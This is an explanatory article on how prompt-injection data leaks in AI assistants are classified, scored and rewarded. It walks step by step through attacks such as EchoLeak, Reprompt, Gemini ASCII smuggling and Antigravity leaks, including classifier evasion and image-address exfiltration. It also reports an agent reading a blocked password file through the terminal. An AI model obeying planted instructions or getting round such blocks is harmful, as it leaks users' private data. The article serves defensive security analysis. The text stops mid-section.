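# How prompt-injection data leaks are classified, scored and rewarded in vulnerability programs

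## What is a prompt-injection data leak, and who decides how it is recorded?

A prompt-injection data leak happens when prompt injection causes private data to reach an attacker through an AI assistant. In prompt injection, a language model treats text as an instruction although the person or system it works for did not give it as one. The text may arrive in an email, a web form or a shared document. Companies have connected assistants to all three, and strangers can often put text in them.

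Security researchers who find such a leak usually report it privately to the vendor, which decides whether the report describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. An authorised organisation, often the vendor itself, decides whether the flaw gets a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Other people decide its score, the finder's payment and its place in lists of known attack types. These parties work from different documents and do not always agree.

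Their choices may also affect how vendors fix the leak. A vendor can block the one route the data left through (a channel fix) or stop outside text from steering an assistant that has access to private data (a root-cause fix). The root-cause fix is much harder, and a vendor that gets the same credit for either may have little reason to attempt it.

### How an outsider's text reaches the model

A language model is not normally trained on a particular company's private files. When a user asks an enterprise assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, the assistant therefore searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to Itay Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), Copilot searches the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files,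 internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's words can end up in the same prompt as the company's documents.

According to Microsoft's guidance, the software then joins the outside text to the user's request and passes the combination to the model, which may mistake part of the outside text for a command. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the instructions in content the assistant reads instead of typing them into the assistant. The attacker can hide the instructions from the user with white text on a white background, but instructions in a plain text file can also work.

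Developers can label the outside text. Microsoft's technique, Spotlighting, marks or re-encodes the text and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside it. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An injected instruction leaks nothing until the data has a way out, which security researchers call an exfiltration channel. Microsoft describes four kinds:

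- An image whose web address contains the stolen data. The browser requests the image automatically, and the request delivers the address, data included, to the attacker's server.
- A link built the same way, which works only if the user clicks it.
- A tool the assistant can operate, such as one that writes to a public code repository.
- A covert channel, in which the attacker learns a single bit of information from whether the assistant used a tool or not.

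The channel also affects who can notice the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that targeted users who had connected it to Gmail. The agent visited the attacker's web address from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

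### EchoLeak, step by step

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security demonstrated in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack by Reddy and Gujral (2025), the attacker starts with no account in the victim's organisation and cannot put questions to Copilot, but can email an employee who occasionally uses it for ordinary work.

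Microsoft used a classifier, a separate program trained to recognise injected instructions, to keep them from reaching the model. Aim's researchers evaded it by wording the email as though its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia points out that injected text can be on almost any subject and in almost any tone or language, and that good examples for training a classifier are scarce. This step depends on the model. The email looks like office correspondence to a person, and it is an attack only because a language model may act on it.

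The email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it to answer someone's question. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a point in a mathematical space and select the points nearest to the question, so a short email is likely to match few questions. The researchers therefore sent a long email with sections on common office topics, such as employee leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. They did not know which retrieval method Copilot used, but in their demonstration Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. Copilot was designed to use outsiders' emails as sources for answers, so no filter failed at this step.

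*Retrieval of private data.* The instructions told the model to choose the most sensitive item in its context and put it in a web address. According to Ravia, the context could include the chat history, any files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. This step depends entirely on the model's behaviour.

Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, images and headings. Microsoft had programmed it to remove links to outside websites before the user saw an answer. The filter recognised the usual notation, in which the address directly follows the link text, but missed another form, in which the address sits on a separate line and a label connects it to the text. This incomplete output filter is an ordinary flaw that a programmer can correct without changing the model. If the attack chain stopped here, the attacker would still need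 the victim to click the link.

Images have the same two notations as links, and the filter had the same gap for them. When Copilot's answer contained an image instead of a link, the browser tried to load it without a click, as browsers have always done with images.

*The allowed domain.* Microsoft's content security policy let the Copilot page load images only from listed domains, and the attacker's server was not on the list. Several Microsoft services were listed, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch another address on request. A SharePoint service did, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did so without this condition. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

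Sources name this last flaw differently. In the blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls it an open redirect, in which a trusted site sends the browser on to an untrusted one. In Ravia's account, the Microsoft server makes the request itself, which fits better with Reddy and Gujral's label, server-side request forgery. Web developers knew about both flaws long before language models.

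The email also told the model not to cite it as a source. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### Two halves of one attack

The filter gap, the image loading and the Teams service are matters of conventional web security. The rest of the chain depends on how a language model reads text and on what Copilot's designers let it read. Ravia makes a similar division, describing a mixture of traditional and AI vulnerabilities with prompt injection at the core.

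Neither the web half nor the model half leaks data by itself. Willison calls the general conditions for a leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. The way out is usually the easiest to remove, because engineers can block a known channel with certainty, whereas Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models. Many later disagreements over such leaks stem from this difference. Reviewers who look at the web half see a familiar bug that is fixed once someone corrects the filter, while those who look at the model half expect the same attack to return through another channel.

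Aim Security proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for the model half. Ravia says a scope violation occurs when an attacker's instructions, coming from untrusted input, make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. On this view, an email from outside the organisation should have no power over data from inside it. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with high privileges but does what a low-privileged user wants. The case for a new term rests on a precedent from older software, where engineers could build a defence specifically against stack overflows once they had distinguished them from buffer overflows in general.

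Willison sees no new pattern that needs a name. Language models have never been able to take account of where text came from once it is in the prompt, and Willison rightly argues that this has always been the root of prompt injection. Ravia's term is still useful for describing the result, since it separates an injected instruction that only changes the tone of a summary from one that reaches private files. Microsoft's public record of the flaw uses "AI command injection" instead of Ravia's term.

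Claims that EchoLeak came first need some care, because *Trust No AI* (2024) documents a closely related earlier attack on the same product. Reddy and Gujral describe prompt-injection attacks before EchoLeak as largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches, but a researcher found this one in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. An email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and put the results, as invisible characters, into a link that the victim had to click. EchoLeak needed no click, which is why Aim called it zero-click. The victim only had to use Copilot in the ordinary way, by asking a question that brought up the email.

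### Disclosure and repair

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles vulnerability reports for the company. Reddy and Gujral date the first repair work to the spring and the full fix to May. Copilot is a hosted service that runs on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim both publicly disclosed the flaw on June 11.

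SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Customers would have had trouble checking this because the attack showed so little on screen. Ravia also knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack.

Less is public about what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention the removal of label-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, which is a channel fix. They also mention options, "reportedly" introduced, to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts. These options come closer to addressing the cause but make Copilot somewhat less useful.

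### From report to record

The bodies that classify a leak have names that outsiders rarely meet:

- **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identifier, and EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711.
- A **CNA** (CVE Numbering Authority) is an organisation that may assign those identifiers within an agreed scope. Many vendors, Microsoft among them, are CNAs for their own products.
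- **CWE** (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a list of kinds of flaw. CVE names the individual case and CWE the type.
- **CVSS** (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) turns a set of ratings, such as whether the attacker needs the victim's help, into a severity score from 0 to 10.
- **OWASP**, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten leading risks for applications built on language models.
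- **MITRE ATLAS** is a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The non-profit MITRE maintains it, and also helps to run the CVE Program.

For a flaw in a Microsoft product, the work divides as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | By what document |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a vulnerability? | MSRC triage team | Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability and its AI bug bar |
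| How severe is it, and will Microsoft fix it now? | MSRC and product engineers | AI bug bar |
| Does it get a CVE identifier? | Microsoft as CNA, subject to dispute | CVE Program's rules for CNAs |
| What kind of flaw is it? | Microsoft as CNA | CWE list |
| What is its score? | Microsoft, and other bodies separately | CVSS specification |
| Does the finder get paid? | Microsoft's bounty team | Terms of the bounty program in question |
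| Which type of attack is it? | Anyone who analyses it | OWASP list, MITRE ATLAS |

A finder submits the report through an online portal. According to Microsoft, triage typically takes up to two business days, and reproducing the issue and rating its severity can take up to two weeks more. Microsoft rates severity using a published table called the bug bar. The version for AI systems rates prompt injection by its effect. Stealing another user's data is Critical if it requires no user interaction and Important if it requires one or more clicks. The table gives no severity for an injection that only influences what the model writes. On this scale, EchoLeak would have been Important with the link, which required a click. It became Critical when conventional web flaws involving an image and the Teams service removed the need for a click.

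Microsoft sends cases rated Important or Critical to engineers for a fix. It closes cases rated Low or Moderate at this stage and marks them "Complete" in the portal, but warns finders that "Complete" does not mean the flaw has been fixed.

CVE records follow different rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition sets no minimum severity, so a leak that Microsoft closes as Moderate could still qualify.

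The vendor's CNA has the right of first refusal on assigning a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign one or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE Program must make its own determination. If the flaw is not yet public, the finder can dispute the vendor's conclusion that no vulnerability exists.

There was no such dispute over EchoLeak. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the CVE record with additions from other databases, shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on April 9, 2025, about two months before publishing it. Microsoft used one identifier for the whole chain, although Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in it. Under the current rules, a CNA should treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability and give separate identifiers to flaws that a vendor can fix independently.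 EchoLeak could be classified either way, because the chain needed all its parts but Microsoft could have fixed the link filter without changing the Teams service.

A CNA must state the type or cause of the flaw, and the rules recommend using CWE. The change log in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, shows that Microsoft first chose CWE-77, command injection. The record now lists the broader CWE-74, which covers injection in general.

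Three organizations assessed the flaw, and nobody has to reconcile their assessments. Microsoft scored it 9.3. A month later the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, added its own score of 7.5, and both scores remain in GCVE's copy. By then the US cybersecurity agency CISA had assessed the flaw on a different system, recording no known exploitation, an attack that criminals could automate, and a "total" technical impact.

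A bug bounty program pays outside researchers for reports that meet its rules. Microsoft's bounty team takes up a case only after the severity assessment, and the company has sole discretion over which reports qualify. It may pay before a fix is ready, and it tells researchers not to take an award as a sign that the fix is complete.

The bounty team considers severity, but severity alone doesn't decide whether a researcher is paid. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot, which researchers must test with a personal account. A Critical flaw in the workplace product, where EchoLeak was found, falls outside that program, though Microsoft may still pay under its standard award policy. The program also offers awards for Moderate flaws, but the general procedure is to close reports of such flaws without a fix. In principle, a researcher could therefore be paid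 for a leak that Microsoft has decided not to fix for now.

*Attack lists.* The people who write about an attack, not a central authority, decide which OWASP entries it falls under, and their choices differ. Ravia names three entries for EchoLeak and considers prompt injection the best single fit. Reddy and Gujral classify each step of the chain and use more entries, including one for the hidden instructions and another for the link in the answer. A security team that counts incidents by category would get different totals depending on which classification it used.

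## When do vendors call a leak a vulnerability, and when intended behavior?

Vendors sometimes agree that a prompt injection worked and still close the report. Their triage teams are looking for a flaw that the company has to repair, and a model that follows a stranger's instructions may not count as one. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, the reasons for refusing came down to four questions:

- Did the attack cross a security boundary, meaning a limit that the vendor undertakes to enforce, such as the separation between two users' accounts?
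- Did it harm anyone except the person who carried it out?
- Did the user approve the risky step, or choose the settings that allowed it?
- Does the flaw lie in the vendor's product, or in an assistant that a customer built with it?

### Security boundaries and Russell's Copilot reports

In early January 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot. According to the IT security company TecnetOne, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Russell also got a forbidden file type past the upload filter by encoding the file as plain text and rebuilding it inside the session, and ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

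Microsoft closed the reports, saying the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. The security blog HackingPassion quotes the company as concluding that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities."

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs, so Copilot's behaviour can't be an unavoidable limitation of language models. This is a good answer to the people who defended Microsoft on that ground, and it suggests that Microsoft could check inputs more strictly. But Microsoft's own reasons were about harm, and the comparison with Claude doesn't show that the four findings harmed anyone. A user who gets a banned file past the filter gains access only to their own file.

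Leaks of the system prompt are harder to classify. According to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP does not consider exposure of the prompt a vulnerability in itself, but sees a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the developer relies on it to enforce security rules. In early 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* likewise covered prompt extraction only when the prompt contained sensitive information. TecnetOne does not mention any secret in the prompt that Russell obtained.

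Some people outside the vendors draw the same line. On December 22, 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners published four "distinct security issues" in the public chatbot of the train company Eurostar. The blogger mldangelo objected that a vulnerability generally needs both a crossed boundary and a demonstrated impact, such as stolen data or an unauthorised action. By that standard, most of the Eurostar findings were expected model behaviour or chances to harden the product, and one was a minor web bug.

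A boundary can also depend on where the attacker starts. In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) describe two ways to steal the token that identifies a user of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, to the model behind it. An attacker who already had a malicious program on the victim's computer could take the token from Antigravity's memory. Google dismissed that report under its policy of ignoring attacks that need local access. On a Mac, Antigravity also served a page containing the token to anyone on the same network. Google fixed that flaw in January 2026 and paid a bounty. Neither attack used prompt injection, but they illustrate the boundary test because they exposed the same token and differed only in where the attacker started.

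### Whose data leaves

About a week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft fixed a Copilot injection that it did accept as a vulnerability. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes the attack, called Reprompt, which researchers at the security company Varonis found. The attacker sends the victim a Copilot link containing a prompt. One click runs the prompt, and Copilot sends out the victim's name, location and details from past chats, even after the victim closes the window.

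Microsoft had built guardrails against this kind of leak, but they covered only the first request. The injected prompt told Copilot to make each request twice, and the second one got through. Ars Technica quotes a Varonis researcher who blamed Microsoft for designing the guardrails badly. According to HotHardware's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*, Varonis reported the flaw on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 13, 2026. The flaw affected only the personal version of Copilot.

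Reprompt and Russell's reports both depended on a model following instructions it should have ignored, but only Reprompt sent one person's data to another. Microsoft later fixed CoSnitch, another chain of Copilot flaws found by Varonis, which let an attacker reach the victim's emails, stored files and calendar. In one step, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, a web page planted instructions in Copilot's permanent memory of the victim, where they remained even after a password change.

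The same distinction appears in the vendors' written rules. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes injections that have no security impact on users other than the attacker. Google's 2025 rules excluded misleading or offensive content that people generate in their own sessions, but covered injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account.

The victim test is harder to apply when the attacker's own session contains someone else's information. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, tested a company's support assistant that refused every direct question about itself. When El Yadini asked for raw JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose, the assistant returned its tool calls, its safety classifier's output, and internal documents it had retrieved. No other user lost anything, but the company did if it meant to keep those documents private. A vendor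 that dismisses everything inside the attacker's own session would miss this leak, while one that asks, as OWASP does, what the exposed text contains would catch it.

### Hidden characters in Gemini

Google and its critics disagreed about whether misleading a user counts as harm. On September 18, 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported that Gemini follows instructions written in a block of Unicode characters that most screens don't display. Hiding text this way is called ASCII smuggling.

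*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by Markopoulos (vict0ni), describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" on screen but contains more text when Gemini reads it aloud or summarises it. Cyber Security News gives the example of a favourable product review with invisible text that makes an AI summary recommend a scam shop.

BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google took no action because, according to the company, the attack "can only result in social engineering," which means tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) says this places the responsibility on the user. According to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, FireTail replied that removing a means of social engineering does make users safer.

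FireTail has the stronger argument here, because users can't guard against text they can't see. FireTail also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to strip the characters out, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not, so the usual excuse that such problems are inherent to language models doesn't apply. Stripping one block of characters is ordinary text processing, but it is only a partial fix. Security Boulevard's *Peek a Boo Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that FireTail later used other invisible characters to hide instructions behind an emoji. That worked on Gemini and Grok but failed on several other models, including DeepSeek.

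Google's reason also depends on what the model can do after reading the hidden text. If Gemini only writes a summary, the worst result may well be a deceived reader. In Antigravity, Gemini can run commands. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, the researcher Johann Rehberger describes putting invisible instructions in a source file and a work ticket. Antigravity followed them without anyone deceiving the developer. Rehberger first reported the weakness when Gemini was still called Bard. Because Google has not removed it from the model or the API, every product built on Gemini inherits it.

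Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes two other ways to get instructions into Gemini with almost no social engineering. The attacker could put them in a server log entry that an administrator later asked Gemini to summarise, or in a search that the attacker's page added to the victim's history.

Microsoft treated invisible characters differently in 2024, when it accepted and fixed the Copilot leak that used them to hide the results of an inbox search in a link. According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Microsoft's security team was working on what it called a comprehensive fix that May. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because FireTail's attack used the characters to bring in instructions rather than to send out private data.

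### What counts as approval

A dispute over GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, was about consent. The assistant adds the names of files in the open folder to the model's prompt. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack in which one file's name is an instruction to open that file. The file contains another instruction, to run a setup script that sends a file from the user's computer to the attacker's website. The user only has to type something into the chat, even a greeting, and approve some of the actions. The attack did not work every time.

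Tenable contacted GitHub, which Microsoft owns, on July 9, 2025, and submitted the finding to Microsoft on August 6. On October 3 Microsoft replied that the finding was not a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. This editor feature asks users whether they trust a folder before code in it can run freely. In its explanation, Microsoft referred to a user who manually adds a malicious file.

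Tenable notes that the file could already be in a project when the victim downloads it. Users who let the assistant work through a task may also quickly approve its actions without understanding them, and running a setup script is normal in a new project. Tenable repeated the attack successfully on October 20. Two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the data with its engineers, but according to Tenable's advisory, no fix will come.

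Microsoft's position is reasonable when a user marks a stranger's folder as trusted, since a malicious script in that folder could have done damage without any AI. But a developer who trusts a project enough to work on it hasn't necessarily agreed to let the assistant follow instructions in a file's name. Whether the leak counts as a vulnerability depends on what the user agrees to by accepting the trust prompt.

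Anthropic relied on consent more heavily in February 2026. Claude Desktop Extensions connect Claude to online services and the user's computer. They run with the user's full privileges, so they can read files, use stored passwords and execute commands. In LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a researcher created a Google Calendar event containing plain instructions to download and run code. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude passed the instructions to an extension that runs commands. The demonstration stole no data, but code with those privileges could have.

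Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying it "falls outside our current threat model." In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company explains that users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has allowed the tools to run without asking for approval, and advised the same caution as with any third-party software. LayerX's Roy Paz, who gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, answered that AI providers encourage people to grant deep access to their data and then disclaim responsibility. Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that states who secures what.

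CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed LayerX's facts. The disagreement was over whether a vendor must ship safe settings or a customer's security chief must choose them.

LayerX and Anthropic were describing different acts of consent. The user had agreed to connect a calendar and to install a tool that runs commands, and had switched off the prompts. LayerX objects that nobody had agreed to let text from the calendar reach that tool, which it says should require explicit, informed consent at least once. Anthropic's comparison with third-party software is fair for the installation but doesn't cover what happens next, because ordinary software doesn't take instructions from anyone who can send its owner a calendar invitation. Still, a user who turns off every prompt also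 removes the point at which a warning could have appeared, so the case for calling this a vulnerability is weaker than it would be for an attack that works on default settings.

Approval can fail even when the approval prompt appears. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) hid instructions in the title of a web page, disguised as a repair procedure for a broken software build, and asked Antigravity to do what the page said. Before acting, Antigravity asked the user to approve the creation of a "visual debug token". It did not show the command, which would list the computer's stored secrets, or the address that would receive one of them. The user approved, and the secret was sent out inside an image address.

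Odson and Morris conclude that a permission prompt protects people only if it shows the actual command and destination. They also report that vendors have begun to classify this type of leak as expected behaviour, partly because a human is supposed to be watching. Their demonstration somewhat favours the attacker, since few careful users would tell a coding tool to obey an unknown page, but the permission prompt would have the same flaw with a more ordinary request.

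### The vendor's product or the customer's agent

Many companies build their own assistants on a vendor's platform, and when one of these leaks data, the question is whether the flaw is the vendor's or the company's. In July 2025 the security company Zenity replicated an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. An email containing a prompt injection made the replica reply to the attacker with customer records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the result sobering, although its author admits to being instinctively suspicious of researchers' reports.

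A vendor can fairly say that the customer chose to let this agent read strangers' emails, look up customer records and send replies. That defence is less convincing when the vendor sells the platform to people with no security training. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) points out that any employee can build an agent in Copilot Studio without writing code. Tenable's test agent, a travel-booking assistant, revealed credit card details and booked a trip for $0.

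Sometimes the platform clearly isn't at fault. El Yadini says LangChain, the software framework behind the support assistant that revealed its internals, was not at fault, and recommends that the company filter the assistant's output. Salesforce made a similar argument about its own platform when it described a leak called PipeLeak as specific to the customer's configuration.

Other leaks occur even when the customer has done everything right. *OpenAI API Logs Unpatched Data Exfiltration*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes how an attacker plants an injection in data that a customer's assistant reads. The customer's system flags the assistant's suspicious answer for review, and a developer opens the conversation log on OpenAI's website. The log page then loads the image in the answer, which sends the private data to the attacker. OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability and began work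 on a fix only after PromptArmor published the article.

Atlassian, which makes workplace software, lets customers turn off web search for its assistant Rovo throughout an organisation. PromptArmor found that Rovo leaked project tickets and documents even with web search off, because the setting did not disable the tool that opens web addresses. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the firm reported this on May 23, 2026, and received a case number and thanks but nothing further in more than two months. Atlassian has therefore not explained its position, but it could hardly blame the customer's configuration.

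### Known issues in Antigravity

Google launched Antigravity in November 2025, and researchers reported data leaks within days. One found that Antigravity would load an image whose address contained stolen data, and wrote that Google had "flagged my report as intended behavior." *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researcher and adds that Google's page for bug hunters lists both data leaks and command execution through prompt injection as known issues. Known issues earn no reward, but Google says it is working to fix them.

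Those two labels don't fit together well, since a company has little reason to fix behaviour it intended. Google's page, as copied into a Hacker News discussion by a participant, reads more like an admission than a defence. Google writes that the agent is cautious about opening sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement", and that outside content can influence the agent to leak them.

Rehberger says Google started publishing the list only after reports had come in. Antigravity is based on Windsurf, an older coding tool whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reports that Google invited researchers to report bugs and promised public updates as it released fixes.

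PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* contains the most detailed leak:

1. A developer asks Antigravity for help with an Oracle product and gives it the address of a guide found online.
2. The guide contains instructions in one-point type. They tell the agent to collect code and passwords and to submit them to a tool that will supposedly help the developer understand the code.
3. Antigravity's default settings block the agent from reading the file that contains the passwords. The agent prints the file with a terminal command instead, which the setting doesn't cover.
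4. The agent puts the passwords into a web address and opens it in Antigravity's built-in browser. The browser visits only approved sites, but Google's default list included a site where anyone can create an address and record the requests that reach it.

PromptArmor's researchers accepted the settings that Antigravity recommends to new users, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. The leak also requires the developer to have set up the browser feature. Google warns new users about data leaks, but the researchers doubt that people will watch every step in a product designed to run several agents in the background. They did not report the leak to Google because Google had already said it knew of the risk.

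Google did accept another Antigravity injection a few weeks later, in which a researcher at Pillar Security got past Secure Mode, a stricter setting for cautious users. According to CyberScoop, Pillar reported this on January 6, 2026, and Google patched it on February 28 and paid a bounty. Secure Mode was an explicit promise, so Google treated bypassing it as a vulnerability. The setting that blocks password files seems to be a promise too, since a user who reads it would expect the agent not to access those files by any means.

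### Is injection itself the flaw?

The argument for counting only demonstrated impact starts from the premise that every model is susceptible to prompt injection. In June 2026, the OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). That September, Willison (2026) described a new attack by Rehberger on the protections of a leading coding agent. If every model is susceptible, a report that only shows a model obeying planted text gives the vendor no new information. Michael Bargury, writing as mbgsec (2025) in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, further concludes that it makes little sense to report each success privately and wait for a fix that can't come.

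Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, makes the argument most carefully. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, estimates that in about 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application allows the model's output to do. In Thacker's example, an assistant reads a user's email, and one hostile message contains instructions to summarize the inbox. The assistant could then leak the summary through an image address, an email or a web request. The developer would fix the first by restricting which sites can supply images, the second by asking the user to approve outgoing mail, and the third by limiting which web addresses the assistant may open, for example to those the user has supplied.

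Thacker counts these as three bugs. Some bounty programs close the later reports as duplicates because each title contains "prompt injection", which costs the finders money and may leave two of the flaws unfixed. Thacker therefore advises researchers to name the leak in the title instead of the injection. The 95% figure is one practitioner's impression, and Thacker has a financial interest in how programs count reports, but the examples don't depend on that figure.

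Thacker also describes the remaining cases, in which injection is the vulnerability. For example, an AI system might read security logs and raise an alarm when it finds an attack. An intruder who can write to the logs may be able to stop the model from raising the alarm by inserting text. Restricting the output would not help, because the harm is a missing alarm, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of the system.

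This argument supports Microsoft's decision to close reports that exposed only a system prompt. But it doesn't justify dismissing a leak of private files on the ground that injection is unavoidable, because Thacker counts the leak itself as the bug.

The opposing argument concerns the product's design. Willison's "lethal trifecta" can be read as a test under which a product that meets all three conditions is unsafe before anyone attacks it. Meta turned this into a guideline for developers, the Rule of Two, which a participant quotes on Hacker News. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect injections, an agent should combine no more than two of the following in one session: untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have a human supervisor or an equally reliable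 check.

Disclosures across vendors support this view. Breached.company's *The Lethal Trifecta Strikes* lists four products in which researchers disclosed the same pattern between January 7 and 15, 2026: IBM Bob, Superhuman AI, Notion AI and Claude Cowork. A shared design is a likelier explanation than four unrelated mistakes. Vendors may prefer to see separate mistakes because, according to LayerX, fixing the architecture would mean limiting what the assistant can do on its own, which they tend to resist.

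### Both arguments applied to Antigravity

PromptArmor's leak from Antigravity is a fair test of both views, since it needed no unusual settings and the leaked passwords belonged to someone other than the attacker. On Thacker's view, it is plainly a vulnerability, or several, because Google could start work on specific fixes right away. It could take the recording site off the default list and apply the block on password files to terminal commands.

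Thacker's method produces a growing list of bugs and would never lead a reviewer to conclude that the combination is the defect. PromptArmor found three more leaks that did not need the browser. Rehberger found two, one through images and one through a tool that reads web pages, and in June 2026 Odson and Morris described another that used images. Some of these probably overlap, but each one that doesn't would count as a new bug with its own fix. The method also implies that nothing was reportable until somebody built a working attack, even though Google stated on its own page that nothing enforced the agent's caution.

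The design argument is stronger for Antigravity, which reads web pages, can open the developer's files, and can send requests to outside sites. Anyone who knew this could have predicted before the launch that it would leak data, and that closing one route would leave others.

But the same list describes nearly every coding agent. In the Hacker News discussion, Willison points out that agents able to run commands are far more useful because they can test the code they write, but that they can also read any file. Calling all such products flawed gives a reviewer no way to decide which reports to fix first. The design argument also applies equally to Antigravity and to a competitor with the same features but a better list of approved sites, although that difference matters a great deal to users.

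The remedies that follow from the design argument can fail too. Human supervision did not help the user who approved a "debug token". Limiting how data can leave is more dependable but still needs careful engineering. Willison admired how Anthropic had designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent leaks, but another researcher found a flaw in it.

The two arguments differ more over reports with no demonstrated leak than over Antigravity. Under both, the developer's passwords were lost because of a flaw in Google's product, so "intended behavior" describes the loss poorly. "Known issue" is more accurate, but it determines only whether Google pays for the report. A vendor could record the dangerous combination once, as a design weakness with a plan for reducing it, and still accept each new working leak as a separate bug. Google's list partly records the weakness in this way. But Google refuses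 to pay for new leaks that exploit it, which gives researchers less reason to look for the routes that remain open, and PromptArmor did not report the one it had found.

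## When does a leak get a CVE identifier?

A vendor can fix a leak and thank the finder without ever giving the flaw a CVE identifier. On April 15, 2026, Capsule Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, described two leaks that worked in almost the same way, one in a Microsoft product and one in a Salesforce product. Microsoft had already assigned an identifier to its leak, but Salesforce assigned none. Both companies are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), so they were applying the same rules.

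### What the rules count as a vulnerability

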